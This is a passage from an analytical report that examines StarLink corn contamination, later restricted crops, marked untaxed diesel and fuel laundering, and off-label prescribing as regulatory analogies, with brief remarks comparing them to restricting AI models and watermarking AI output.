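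They first checked that the ratio between corn and sorghum prices had been stable, using daily prices from 1989 and monthly prices from 1975. They then ran a statistical test for lasting shifts in the average ratio, without specifying a date in advance. They found a shift on 17 July 2000, when corn began to fall relative to sorghum. It fell roughly 15% in about two weeks.

Part of that drop came from a rise in the price of sorghum. To separate the two, Carter and Smith used a model built on data from before 2000 to forecast both prices for the six weeks after 17 July. Corn was 6.8% cheaper than forecast, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 9.4%. They conclude the price stayed down for at least a year. A conventional event study with the stock market as its benchmark estimated a fall of 5% or 6%, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect.

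The timing is a problem for this result, because the shift came two months before the public knew about the taco shells. When the news broke, the corn price in central Illinois went from $1.54 a bushel to $1.51 and ended the week at $1.60. Carter and Smith argue that traders already expected trouble. Japan had been testing since April, and Aventis had sent EPA its survey of growers in January. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence of what traders knew in July, and their method can date a shift but can't identify its cause. Sorghum also moved first, jumping 8% in two days, while corn didn't fall until the following week.

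Han and Garcia (2015), in *Relative Impact of StarLink and MIR162*, applied the same method to prices up to 2015 and also found a break that they link to StarLink. This supports a shift in 2000 but doesn't settle what caused it. US corn growers earned about $17 billion a year, so if StarLink caused a 6.8% fall, it cost them roughly $1.2 billion. Most of that money would have come from farmers who never planted StarLink, and much of it would have gone to livestock producers through cheaper feed.

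### The allergy inquiry

About 50 people said that eating the corn had made them ill. In October 2000 EPA asked FDA to help investigate, and FDA brought in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Investigators tested blood from 17 people for signs of an allergic response to Cry9C. In June 2001 they reported finding no evidence that Cry9C had caused the reactions. Government tests also found no StarLink in 10 of 11 food samples from people who had complained.

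The negative results were reassuring about those 17 people, but they couldn't show that Cry9C was harmless. The sample was small and included only people who had suspected the corn and reported it. Some of EPA's outside scientific advisers questioned how well the blood test worked. They also asked why the government hadn't looked for more cases through doctors, and officials said they lacked the money. One Florida optometrist told the advisers that he was allergic to StarLink despite his negative result.

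In November 2000, the advisers judged from Cry9C's biochemical properties that there was a "medium likelihood" that it was a potential allergen. But they saw a low probability that it would cause allergies in the population, because people were eating so little of it. They still held both views in July 2001.

Aventis was by then asking EPA to allow up to 20 parts per billion of Cry9C in food. That is about the lowest level the strips can detect, so the change would have legalised almost any corn that passed the test. To approve it, EPA needed reasonable certainty that 20 parts per billion would do no harm. The advisers couldn't give that assurance for any level. According to EPA, they lacked reliable data on how little of a single food protein can set off a reaction in a highly sensitive person, and they had no estimate of how much Cry9C infants on a corn-rich diet consumed. EPA refused the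 request on 27 July 2001, and the legal limit stayed at zero.

Later evidence makes serious harm look unlikely. EPA reported in 2008 that the lowest doses known to cause even mild reactions to major allergens such as peanut and milk were between 10 and 100 micrograms per meal. Its high-end estimate for Cry9C in 2000, 57 micrograms a day, falls within that range, so the caution at the time was reasonable. But nobody had reliably linked an allergic reaction to Cry9C by 2008, and reported allergies to corn hadn't increased. Such reports would probably have revealed a powerful allergen but might have missed a weak one.

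### Monitoring from 2001 to 2008

Aventis set up a separate company, StarLink Logistics, to run the clean-up. It supplied free test strips to mills and grain elevators, and by 2008 more than 400 sites had run over 4 million tests on more than 4 billion bushels of corn. The table combines EPA's figures from that programme with the Japanese import tests that Carter and Smith reproduce.

| Period | Corn tested | Share testing positive |
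|---|---|---|
| April to September 2000 | Japanese feed imports | 67% (20 of 30) |
| October 2000 to March 2001 | Japanese feed imports | 47% (34 of 72) |
| April and August 2001 | US grain | About 9.5% |
| April to September 2001 | Japanese feed imports | 15% (8 of 53) |
| October 2001 to March 2002 | Japanese feed imports | 11% (5 of 45) |
| April to September 2002 | Japanese feed imports | 9.5% (4 of 42) |
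| September 2004 to August 2005 | US grain | 0.04% |
| October 2005 to September 2006 | US grain | 0.01% |

The 2001 figure for US grain may be too low, since separate USDA testing that year found a rate as high as 14%. By 2006, roughly seven of the programme's about 70,000 monthly tests were positive.

Testing and diversion removed millions of bushels of StarLink corn, but ordinary consumption also removed much of it. No new StarLink was planted after 2000 and seed companies screened their stock, so each harvest replaced more of the old grain. The US Grains Council, a trade body, calculated that the country's corn stores had emptied and refilled five or six times by 2007. Downloaded copies of an AI model would not be used up in this way.

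The fall in how much Cry9C people ate is harder to measure, because the 2000 and 2006 estimates used different methods. In 2000 EPA estimated that 99.9% of Americans consumed less than 57 micrograms a day. This was a deliberately high upper bound, made before there was much monitoring data. EPA's advisers thought the method defensible but the result "considerably high", partly because it didn't allow realistically for mixing and processing. The corresponding estimate for 2006 was 0.007 micrograms, about 8,000 times lower. It came from Exponent, a consultancy working for StarLink Logistics, which used a computer simulation to combine measured levels of Cry9C in grain at random with the diets people reported in surveys.

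Some of the 8,000-fold drop therefore reflects the change of method. Aventis's estimates in 2000 were about a seventh of EPA's, mainly because Aventis assumed more mixing with other corn. From that lower starting point, exposure fell about 1,100-fold. Positive tests were also about 950 times rarer in 2006 than in 2001, so a reduction of around a thousandfold seems a safer figure.

As StarLink became scarce, positive results became less informative. A USDA laboratory retested 56 samples that had tested positive in the field in 2004 and 2005, and 42 were negative on a second strip. The laboratory tried a more sensitive test on 23 of those 42 and found traces of what looked like Cry9C in 17. But that test also gave positive results for 129 of 1,132 samples from a national survey, and a second laboratory repeated the work on all 129 and found nothing. The first laboratory even got positive readings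 from corn seed bred in the 1970s and early 1980s, before StarLink existed. EPA suggested that the cause might be faulty materials, a similar protein in other corn, or natural bacteria that make Cry9C.

At EPA's suggestion, Exponent also calculated that if mills stopped testing and accepted all the corn, daily exposure for consumers at the 99.9th percentile would rise by less than 0.0002 micrograms. In March 2008, more than seven years after the last StarLink harvest, EPA advised FDA to withdraw its recommendation that mills test for Cry9C.

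Eight trade associations supported the advice, and two anonymous members of the public opposed it. One of the opponents pointed out that nobody had checked the health of mill workers who had breathed in the corn dust. EPA replied that normal dust precautions would have limited the workers' exposure, and that diverting contaminated corn from the mills had reduced it further.

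## Restricted crops after StarLink

On 7 March 2001, EPA announced that it would grant no more split registrations, which approve a crop for animal feed but not for human food. StarLink had been the first crop to receive one and, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), the last. Under the new policy, a company whose crop made its own pesticide would have to show that it was safe for both animals and people, according to *U.S. Agency to Buy Back Corn Seed Mixed with StarLink Variety* (2001), a bulletin from the State Department's International Information Programs.

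EPA made the change because the US grain trade mixes feed corn with food corn. If every pesticide-producing corn on sale is safe to eat, feed corn that ends up at a flour mill is legal and harmless. EPA also began requiring developers to supply a quick test for the modified gene, which FDA had lacked when the taco-shell story broke.

The biotech industry supported the EPA's decision to end split approvals, even though it lost a route to market. According to *BIO reaffirms support of EPA decision to end 'split' biotech crop approvals* (2001), the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group, had called for an end to partial approvals on 25 September 2000, a week after the taco-shell story. Its members had pledged to sell seed for commodity grain only once it met all US requirements for human and animal consumption.

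EPA's power to adopt this policy is less clear. As Taylor and Tick explain, EPA and FDA ordinarily judge the use a company applies for, and they often approve products for animals alone. Neither pesticide law nor food law explicitly lets them refuse a safe animal use because they doubt that anyone can keep the product out of human food. EPA could argue that pesticide law lets it weigh risks against benefits, and that predictable leakage is one of the risks of selling feed corn. The main trade group supported the policy, so companies had little reason to challenge it in court. However, a ban on split approvals would keep a crop off the market if it contained something valuable in animal nutrition but undesirable in human food, even if a company could segregate it well.

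EPA's decision covered only crops that make pesticides. ProdiGene's vaccine corn, Bayer's herbicide-tolerant rice and Syngenta's ethanol corn all fell outside it.

### ProdiGene's vaccine corn

ProdiGene engineered corn to produce a protein for a pig vaccine. The company could grow it only in field trials under permits from the Department of Agriculture (USDA), and had to keep it out of food and feed. The approval was user-limited because it allowed one company to grow the corn at listed sites.

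Kernels left in the ground after a trial can sprout the following year. In 2002 USDA inspectors found a small number of corn plants that had grown this way among ordinary soybeans and ordered ProdiGene to remove them. Before the company did so, the soybeans were harvested and taken to a grain elevator that held 500,000 bushels. USDA discovered the mistake before any of the beans left the elevator and had all of them destroyed. In a separate incident that year, USDA ordered the company to destroy 155 acres of conventional corn that the vaccine corn might have pollinated.

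ProdiGene paid a $250,000 fine, reimbursed USDA for destroying the soybeans and put $1 million into a fund for future clean-ups. It also agreed to outside audits. In 2004 inspectors found evidence that more of its corn might have reached the food or feed supply. Under a 2007 settlement, the company and any successor gave up the right to apply for further field trials.

Of the six releases into the food and feed supply that GAO documented between 2000 and 2008, this was the only one that government inspectors found themselves. They had an address to visit, and corn in a soybean field is easier to see than a gene in a truckload of grain. But after they found the corn, nobody made sure that the company had pulled it up before the harvest. USDA later announced that it would inspect such trials up to five times during the growing season and twice after harvest, and would limit what could grow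 on the site the next year.

### LibertyLink rice 601

Bayer's LLRICE 601 was a long-grain rice that could survive the company's Liberty herbicide. Nobody had permission to sell it. A research facility affiliated with Louisiana State University grew both LLRICE 601 and a conventional variety called Cheniere between 1999 and 2001.

In July 2006 Bayer told USDA that Cheniere, a conventional rice, contained regulated genetic material, which USDA identified as LLRICE 601. The two varieties had grown at the same facility about five years earlier. According to GAO, third-party testing led to the discovery. In December the Arkansas State Plant Board reported that another conventional rice, BASF's Clearfield 131, had also tested positive. That material came from a different Bayer experiment, LLRICE 604, and USDA halted sales and planting of BASF's rice.

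USDA investigated for a year but couldn't determine whether seed had mixed or pollen had drifted, or prove that either had happened at the Louisiana facility. It took no enforcement action against Bayer or the facility.

FDA said the traces posed no health concern, and in November 2006 USDA cleared LLRICE 601 because it closely resembled a rice the agency had already approved. But Japan banned US long-grain rice. The European Union had taken as much as 10% of US long-grain exports until its ports, under new testing rules, turned away so many shipments that the trade effectively ended. A study for Greenpeace, which campaigns against genetically engineered crops, estimated the worldwide cost at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. BASF may have lost millions of dollars in sales because of a competitor's gene.

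Federal regulators could do little for the farmers who lost money. *The Failure of Federal Biotechnology Regulation* (Peck, 2017) lists trade losses among the risks that the US framework for biotechnology isn't meant to cover. Rice growers sued instead, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle their claims. The lawsuits led to a far larger penalty than any regulator imposed, but they took five years, and no one had established how the rice escaped.

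### Why zero tolerance makes leaks expensive

The US government considered LLRICE 601 safe, and ProdiGene's few plants would have been heavily diluted among the soybeans. Both leaks were expensive largely because the permitted amount was zero.

If *L* bushels of a restricted crop escape and mix evenly with other grain until they make up a share *c* of the total, the mixture amounts to *L*/*c* bushels. For example, 10,000 escaped bushels contaminate 1 million bushels if they end up as 1% of the grain, and 100 million if they end up as 0.01%. With a limit of zero, all of that grain is illegal, so further dilution increases the amount of illegal grain even though it reduces people's exposure. With a permitted level *t*, the illegal grain can never exceed *L*/*t* bushels. In this example, a limit of 0.5% would cap it at 2 million bushels, however far the crop spread.

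A zero-tolerance limit becomes stricter as tests become more sensitive, because they can detect traces in grain that would previously have passed. Even sellers who have never handled the restricted crop must test, because a trace from elsewhere could get a shipment rejected.

*Post-Market Oversight of Biotech Foods* (Taylor and Tick, 2003) discusses four ways to handle traces of a crop where it doesn't belong. A government could ban them entirely, but the ban may be unenforceable because avoiding all traces may be physically and economically impossible. It could decide case by case, as the United States did with StarLink, which most observers considered unacceptable. It could set a general threshold based on what the grain trade can achieve, as the European Union was then seeking to do. Or it could assess the safety of traces during field trials, before any have escaped, as the White House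 proposed in August 2002.

US agencies moved towards early assessment. In 2006 FDA invited developers of new food crops to submit their proteins for a voluntary safety review during field trials, and it had completed seven reviews by late 2008. USDA said in 2007 that it might not order a clean-up if an escaped plant was low-risk and resembled one it had already cleared. EPA was stricter about crops that produce pesticides. If residues from a trial could reach food, even at low levels, the developer had to either obtain a legal residue limit or an exemption first, or destroy the affected crops or keep them out of the food supply.

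When USDA proposed formal criteria for when it would not act on traces, 34 of the 46 organisations and experts who stated a preference supported them. Some pointed out that regulators already allow small amounts of pesticide and insect parts in food. Seven wanted the strictest alternative, under which USDA would act on every trace. They argued that there was too little evidence on long-term effects and that organic farmers could lose their export markets because of traces.

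A permitted level of traces could also make developers less careful. USDA's policy partly addresses this because the agency can leave harmless traces in the grain and still fine the company that let them escape.

Such a limit is possible only when someone can say what amount is safe, which EPA's advisers couldn't do for StarLink. Foreign buyers also have to accept the limit, as another leak shows. In 2008 federal agencies announced that Dow had found an unapproved corn, Event 32, in seed that farmers had planted on about 72,000 acres over two years. GAO reports no detectable economic effect. The corn closely resembled a Dow variety that Japan and other importers already accepted, and USDA told them so. USDA also thought Dow's test might not detect such low levels, which may have helped.

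### Enogen: segregation by contract

Syngenta's Enogen corn makes alpha-amylase, an enzyme that breaks starch down into sugar. Ethanol plants need that conversion before yeast can ferment the corn. But in a food mill, small amounts of the enzyme can weaken the starch that gives batter, snacks and cereals their texture. USDA approved Enogen in February 2011. Organic Seed Alliance's *Remember StarLink?* (2011), an advocacy group's response, says both USDA and food industry representatives acknowledged that the corn would harm food quality if it entered the food supply. The group also warned of possible allergies.

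Enogen corn is cleared for food, so a load that ends up in the food supply is legal. Contracts limit its use instead. Growers agree to deliver the corn to ethanol plants that want its enzyme, and they earn a premium. Unlike StarLink's growers, they have a known buyer and lose the premium if they sell the crop elsewhere.

This closed loop will probably leak less. By 2003 customer demand had brought as much as 10% of US corn into systems that preserved its identity, according to Taylor and Tick. People have been less reliable about duties they aren't paid to perform. For example, EPA leaves seed companies to enforce the refuge rule for Bt corn through contracts. In anonymous industry surveys, about 80% of farmers said they complied. Taylor and Tick estimate that the rate in 2001 ranged from about 62% to 82% by region, and some farmers may have overstated their compliance. Seed companies have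 a reason to enforce this rule, because refuges help preserve the value of their own product. Compliance might be lower under a rule that protects only third parties.

Paying growers a premium to keep Enogen corn separate can't stop its pollen from crossing a fence, and their contracts don't bind the neighbours whose corn it fertilises. Corn millers, who had objected to Enogen from the start, have since complained of contamination, which suggests that some of it is escaping segregation. But the complaints don't include a leakage rate, so we can't tell from them whether paid segregation has worked better than StarLink's unpaid version. Separation may not need to be perfect, since a miller only needs to keep the enzyme below the level that spoils the product.

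Because Enogen is legally cleared, a miller whose batch it ruins has to identify the cause, trace the grain and seek compensation privately, whereas Aventis paid for much of the StarLink clean-up. Clearance prevents the huge recalls that come with zero tolerance, but it also leaves nobody in government with a clear duty to look for leaks.

### Monitoring after approval

In 2008, GAO found the same gap across genetically engineered crops. USDA did not systematically oversee crops after clearing them. EPA relied mainly on information from the companies holding the registrations, and FDA didn't routinely test food for restricted crops. The three agencies had no joint programme to find out whether engineered traits were spreading where they could do harm.

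Oversight of field trials was stronger but still limited. From 2005 to 2007, USDA found violations for about 4% of the permits it inspected and in about 2% of its inspections of lower-risk trials. These low rates are weak evidence of compliance, because inspectors examined records and fields but USDA lacked the resources to develop genetic tests for the surrounding land. When it suspected an escape, it depended on the developer to volunteer a test and samples. Inspectors could spot corn among soybeans but would probably miss one variety of rice growing among another. Between January 2003 and August 2007, USDA recorded 712 actual or potential violations, of which 98 involved a possible release into the environment. Companies reported most of the incidents themselves.

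GAO recommended that the agencies jointly monitor the marketed crops that posed the greatest risks, such as any that might put drugs or industrial chemicals into food, but the agencies agreed only in part. EPA said pesticide-producing crops needed no further monitoring after approval. FDA considered monitoring unnecessary for food from engineered crops and said random sampling for drug-producing crops would be technically difficult and expensive. FDA's position is reasonable for crops that have passed a food-safety review, but much weaker for crops that were never meant to be eaten.

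FDA now publishes its early safety reviews, and in 2011 the three agencies agreed to share confidential information about engineered plants. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) again recommended that USDA improve its oversight and learn more about the effects of unintended mixing. USDA rewrote its rules in May 2020, partly to cover plants made with newer techniques, but a federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024. The agencies never produced the joint monitoring strategy that GAO had recommended, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

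## Untaxed diesel: the same fuel marked for one use

Governments have done better at keeping untaxed diesel out of trucks than at keeping restricted crops out of food. The United States taxes diesel burned on the road but not diesel used for heating, farm machinery and other off-road purposes. Both are the same product, so a truck runs equally well on either.

Before October 1993, the tax exemption for heating fuel was easy to exploit. A trucking company could buy untaxed fuel, supposedly for heating, and put it in its trucks, or a dealer could resell it as road diesel and keep the tax. The two fuels looked alike, so inspectors could learn little by checking a tank and had to audit paperwork instead. A leaflet from the Mississippi Department of Agriculture and Commerce puts the loss to state and federal treasuries at several hundred million dollars.

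### Dye, inspection and penalty

In October 1993 the federal government began requiring red dye in untaxed diesel. The dye goes in at the terminal, the depot where tanker trucks load fuel for delivery, before the fuel reaches thousands of buyers. Because the scheme depends on this step, the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, sets penalties to protect it. Anyone who tampers with a mechanical dye injector owes the greater of $25,000 or $10 per gallon involved. An operator who neglects the injector's security owes $1,000, plus $1,000 for each day the fault goes uncorrected.

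A roadside inspector takes fuel from a truck's tank and looks at the colour. A driver who refuses the inspection faces a $1,000 fine, and officials may hold the vehicle until they have checked it.

The current penalty for using dyed fuel on the road is $10 a gallon, with a minimum of $1,000, on top of the unpaid tax. The minimum rises by $1,000 for each earlier penalty. After two penalties, an offender can appeal to the tax agency only over fraud or error in the chemical analysis or an arithmetic mistake. Company officers and employees who willfully took part are liable along with the company.

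These penalties are large compared with the gain from cheating. Suppose state and federal taxes come to 50 cents a gallon. A driver who fills a 100-gallon tank with dyed fuel saves $50 but risks a $1,000 penalty plus the tax, so cheating loses money on average once inspectors catch about one fill in 20. The dye also makes violations easier to prove, because the law penalises a user who knew, or had reason to know, that the fuel was dyed, and the bright red colour is hard to miss.

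### What happened to sales

Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, compared fuel sales before and after October 1993 and across states to test whether the dye changed behaviour. Sales of taxed diesel rose 26% after that date, while sales of untaxed heating oil fell by a similar amount. A boom in trucking could explain the rise in diesel sales but not the matching fall in heating oil sales. If the entire rise was fuel that trucks had previously burned untaxed, roughly a fifth of road diesel had been escaping the tax.

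The differences between states fit this explanation. Taxed sales rose more in states with higher diesel taxes, where evasion had been more profitable. They also rose more where auditing was probably expensive, which is where a quick colour check would help most.

Heating oil sales also responded more to temperature after the dye was introduced. Cold weather makes households burn more heating oil but doesn't make truckers burn more fuel, so the change suggests that a significant share of the "heating oil" sold before the dye had been going into vehicles.

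Evasion had also reduced the extra revenue from tax increases. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that before the dye was introduced, raising the tax rate by 10% increased revenue by about 6%, compared with 8.5% if there had been no evasion.

Some evaders switched to other fuels. An earlier draft, Marion and Muehlegger (2007), found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel rose after dyeing began. Both could replace untaxed diesel, and neither was dyed at the time. Congress extended the penalties to dyed kerosene in a 1997 law that took effect in July 1998, nearly five years after the diesel rule.

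Marion and Muehlegger also looked for evasion by comparing how buyers responded to taxes and to prices. An honest buyer should react to an extra cent of tax much as to an extra cent on the pump price, but an evader has an additional reason to react to the tax. The pattern after 1993 was consistent with new methods of evasion.

Dye can't expose every kind of fraud. Trucking companies owe diesel tax to each state according to the miles they drive there. In a later paper, Marion and Muehlegger found signs that truckers evade these taxes mainly by understating how many gallons they used. Their fuel is legal and undyed, so a roadside inspector would find nothing wrong with it.

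### Laundering in Britain and Ireland

Britain and Ireland also mark the diesel they tax lightly, which farmers and builders use off-road. British fuel is red and Irish fuel is green, and both have also contained hidden chemical markers. Drivers there have more to gain from cheating than Americans do, because the tax difference is larger. Red diesel cost about 63 pence a litre and road diesel about 133 pence in August 2019, according to the British-Irish Parliamentary Assembly's *Illicit Trade and the Border*.

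Marking the fuel did not prevent large-scale fraud. The National Audit Office's *The Misuse and Smuggling of Hydrocarbon Oil* (2002) reports that diesel fraud on the UK mainland cost £450 million in 2000, up from £200 million the year before. In Northern Ireland the loss on petrol and diesel was £380 million, about half of what the government collected there in fuel duty, although that figure includes revenue lost to drivers who legally filled up across the border.

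Criminal gangs found they could launder the fuel, which means removing the dye and markers, and sell it as road diesel. A roadside inspector then sees fuel of the right colour, and the motorist who bought it may not know it's illegal. In the American scheme, by contrast, the person caught with red fuel is usually the person who saved the tax.

Selling marked diesel as road diesel brought considerable profits. *Tackling Fuel Laundering*, a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, gives June 2016 prices of €0.61 a litre for marked diesel and €1.14 for road diesel. At the tax rates in the report, tax made up about 52 cents of that 53-cent gap, so each 38,000-litre tanker sold this way cost the state about €20,000 in lost tax.

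An environmental rule made laundering easier. Ireland's tax authority, Revenue, told the Irish parliament in 2016 that large-scale laundering escalated in 2011, when new EU standards brought low-sulphur marked diesel onto the market. From then on, marked diesel differed from road diesel only in its dye and markers, so a launderer who removed those had a perfect substitute to sell.

*Testing time for fuel fraud* (2012), from the UK tax authority HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), announced in July 2012 that the two tax authorities were searching internationally for a better marker. They introduced one, Accutrace S10, on 1 April 2015. Accutrace is colourless and chemically similar to diesel, so the usual ways of removing dye don't work on it. Fuel suppliers add it alongside the older markers. If road diesel contains Accutrace but no dye, somebody has probably laundered it. Detecting Accutrace requires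 a gas analyser, and both authorities introduced mobile ones. In Ireland, a state laboratory must confirm the result before a prosecution.

### Did the new marker work?

The table compares official estimates from before and after the new marker. The earlier UK figures come from a ministerial statement in Hansard (2015), the UK Parliament's record, and the later ones come from the British-Irish Parliamentary Assembly. The Irish figure comes from a parliamentary committee, quoted by the Oireachtas (2012).

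| Measure | Early estimate | Last estimate before April 2015 | Estimate after April 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK revenue lost per year | £1.5 billion (2002) | About £100 million (2013–14) | About £100 million (2015–16) |
| Illicit share of diesel in Northern Ireland | 26% (2002) | 8% (2013–14) | 6% (2016–17) |
| Irish revenue lost per year | About €150 million (2012) | No official figure | No official figure |

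Politicians defending the new marker have often cited the fall from £1.5 billion, but nearly all of that fall came before the marker was introduced. The UK total also covers smuggled fuel, so it doesn't measure laundering alone. The minister said in 2015 that it was too early to establish what had caused the improvement since April.

Fuel laundering in Ireland was also shrinking before 2015. Wexford Echo (2016) reports Revenue's estimate that its crackdown had saved up to €200 million in 2014, although Revenue's chairman called the tax loss from laundering "not quantifiable". From 2011 Revenue had made it harder for launderers to buy marked diesel by tightening licensing, making suppliers of marked fuel check their customers, and requiring licensed traders to report every movement of oil electronically.

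The most direct evidence for the period after April 2015 comes from *National Random Sampling Programme of Fuel Licence Holders* (Kennedy and Walsh, 2016). Revenue picked 231 of Ireland's 2,572 licensed sellers of road diesel at random and, in January 2016, tested fuel from the 197 it could sample. None of the fuel contained Accutrace. This means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 40 of the country's licensed sellers had laundered fuel in their tanks that month. Kennedy and Walsh, economists at Revenue, concluded that such sales were negligible.

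But this test is valid only if launderers couldn't remove Accutrace. In a 2018 Commons debate, the MP Ian Paisley argued that gangs could distil the marker out, and that this method left none of the toxic sludge that used to reveal laundering plants (Hansard, 2018). On his account, officials were finding fewer plants because the plants had become harder to find.

HMRC found 35 laundering plants in the year before the change and 18 in the nine months after it, according to a Northern Ireland Department of Justice release. Councils in the Irish border counties of Louth and Monaghan recovered 606 containers of sludge between April and December 2014 and 250 in the same months of 2015. Both falls could be due to less laundering or to a switch to distillation, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

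Robert Jenrick, the minister who replied to Paisley, said no marker was perfect but nobody could remove this one profitably at any scale. He added that none of the plants HMRC had found could remove it successfully. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because HMRC may not have found the best launderers. Officials told the British-Irish Parliamentary Assembly that some gangs were heating fuel to 220 degrees to try to drive off the marker, at considerable risk to people nearby.

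Sales figures are a better check, since launderers need marked diesel whatever method they use. Irish sales of marked diesel fell by 2.2% in 2013 and 9.4% in 2014, then rose only 0.3% in 2015, while road diesel sales grew 9.1%. A large revival of laundering would probably have increased sales of marked diesel and held down sales of road diesel. The new marker therefore seems to have helped preserve the gains against laundering that licensing and reporting had already made.

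Neither country has eliminated the problem. In May 2025, Revenue removed 55,000 litres of fuel from two filling stations and a distributor in Louth on suspicion of laundering (Revenue, 2025). Some drivers use green diesel without laundering it. According to the Irish Farmers Journal's *42 vehicles seized for green diesel misuse in 2026* (2026), officials found green diesel in 2,075 of 123,632 samples from vehicles between 2021 and 2025, or 1.7%. Officers may choose which vehicles to stop, so this isn't an estimate of the share of drivers who misuse it.

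Punishment is also uneven. Figures given to the Oireachtas (2025) show 337 prosecutions over marked diesel between 2021 and October 2025, about one for every six detections. Paisley described a Northern Irish gang that had evaded more than £3 million in duty and run plants at 13 sites. Nine people were convicted, and two went to prison for a combined 16 months.

The marker will need replacing again. HMRC said in a 2023 tender notice that suppliers would add another marker, Accutrace Plus, from January 2024, at the same time as the EU. Any marker on AI output would face similar pressure if people could profit by removing it.

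### What diesel had and corn lacked

Diesel passes through a limited number of terminals and tax warehouses before distribution, so the government can have it marked and counted there. *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold*, a study of American diesel taxes by Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, examines why the point of collection matters: some firms in the supply chain can evade the tax more easily than others. StarLink seed also came from a few companies, but the restriction applied to the grain, which entered the market from thousands of farms.

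Anyone who handles red diesel can see from the dye that its use is restricted, even if they have never read the rules. StarLink's marker protein was invisible, and regulators at first had no test for it, though it couldn't be removed from the grain the way fuel launderers remove dye. A visible colour might have deterred StarLink growers who didn't know about the food ban, while heavier penalties would have done little.

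When an inspector finds red fuel in a truck, it's also fairly clear whom to blame, because the owner or driver gained from the lower price and usually knew what was in the tank. Finding StarLink corn in a taco shell didn't show who was responsible, because the corn could have got there by several routes. Laundered diesel creates a similar problem, which is why Ireland turned to licences and electronic records of where fuel has been.

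Finally, a tax authority can tolerate some leakage, whereas the limit on StarLink in food was zero. If 6% of Northern Ireland's diesel is illicit, the government loses money, but it doesn't have to recall the other 94%, and it can recover unpaid tax from those it catches.

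## Prescription drugs: off-label use and closed distribution

Unlike fuel-tax law, which penalizes truckers for burning untaxed diesel on the road, American drug law has no similar penalty for doctors who prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a condition its approval doesn't cover. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that to win approval, a company must show that its drug is safe and effective for its intended uses. The label then lists those uses along with doses and warnings. But FDA has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019), so doctors may prescribe the drug for conditions the agency has never reviewed.

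The limit instead applies to the manufacturer, which may market the drug only for its approved uses. A company can fully comply with that rule while much of what it sells goes to unapproved uses. For a few very dangerous drugs, FDA goes further and requires closed distribution, in which a sale is allowed only after checks on the doctor, the pharmacy and the patient.

### How much prescribing is off-label

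Off-label use is hard to count because American doctors don't have to record why they prescribe a drug, so researchers usually have to match drugs to diagnoses themselves. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley et al., 2006) did this for 160 commonly prescribed drugs, using a nationally representative survey from 2001. It classified each use as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label without such support. About 21% of prescriptions were off-label, and 73% of those lacked such support, according to the summary in *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*. This means roughly 15% of all the prescriptions were for unapproved uses with little evidence behind them.

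Quebec has better data because doctors using the province's electronic records must give a reason for every new prescription, stopped drug and dose change, and must describe any adverse event, as The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* explains. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, used these records to follow 46,021 primary care patients who received 151,305 new prescriptions. HMP Global Learning Network reports that 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label and that 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on drugs prescribed off-label, compared with 12.5 on drugs prescribed for approved uses.

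That is a 58% higher rate, or about seven extra events for every 10,000 months of treatment. The raw comparison can't show that off-label prescribing caused all of them, since doctors may prescribe off-label for patients who are sicker or whom the approved drugs have already failed to help. But the risk was concentrated in uses without strong evidence, as a regulator would expect.

The newest American estimate is higher, but less certain because it depends on how off-label use is defined. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 people reported in a national household survey between 2016 and 2021. They found that 44% were off-label on a narrow definition, which requires the drug to be approved for the condition it was prescribed to treat, and 25% on a broad one, which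 accepts approval for any condition the patient has. For example, if a patient takes an antidepressant that isn't approved for insomnia to help her sleep, the prescription is off-label on the narrow definition, but counts as approved on the broad one if she also has depression.

Blankart and Lichtenberg also found that 54% of prescriptions went to patients with a condition that the drug's label warns against. A British study they cite found such prescribing in only 4.3 of every 1,000 patients who took several drugs. The gap is so wide that much of it probably comes from how each study defined a conflict between a drug and a condition. But none of these studies suggests that a label alone keeps a drug within its approved uses. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites research in which off-label prescribing made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions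 within six months of approval.

### The case for prescribing beyond the label

Much off-label use treats patients or conditions that clinical trials haven't covered. Researchers have historically excluded children and pregnant women from trials for safety reasons, so many labels don't cover them. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 62% of children's outpatient visits end with an off-label prescription and that 50% to 75% of cancer treatment is off-label. Off-label use is also common in rare diseases, where trials have few patients to recruit and companies are unlikely to recover the cost of running them. If doctors had to follow the label, many of these patients would have no drug.

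Doctors can also find new uses for old drugs by prescribing them off-label, although one doctor rarely sees enough cases to tell a real effect from a placebo effect or a natural recovery. Professional consensus isn't a reliable substitute for a trial either. FDA gives the example of newer antipsychotics. It had generally approved them for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, but doctors commonly prescribed them for behaviour problems. Labels now warn against giving certain antipsychotics to patients with dementia because the drugs increase their risk of death.

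The case for off-label use is therefore strongest for patients who have no approved alternative. It is weaker for the common drugs that Radley and colleagues studied, where most off-label prescriptions had little support. But a rule that separated good off-label uses from bad ones would require someone to judge the evidence for each use, which approval was supposed to do. Changing the label may not be enough to reduce prescribing for unsupported uses. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a study of anaemia drugs in which new label warnings and other policies failed to do so.

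### Policing what the maker says

Because doctors may legally prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, the government prosecutes companies for promoting those uses. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle a federal case over its marketing of several drugs, including the painkiller Bextra, which it had promoted for uses and doses that the FDA had declined to approve. Penalties of that size give a company a strong reason to control its sales staff, but doctors who have already adopted an unapproved use can legally continue it.

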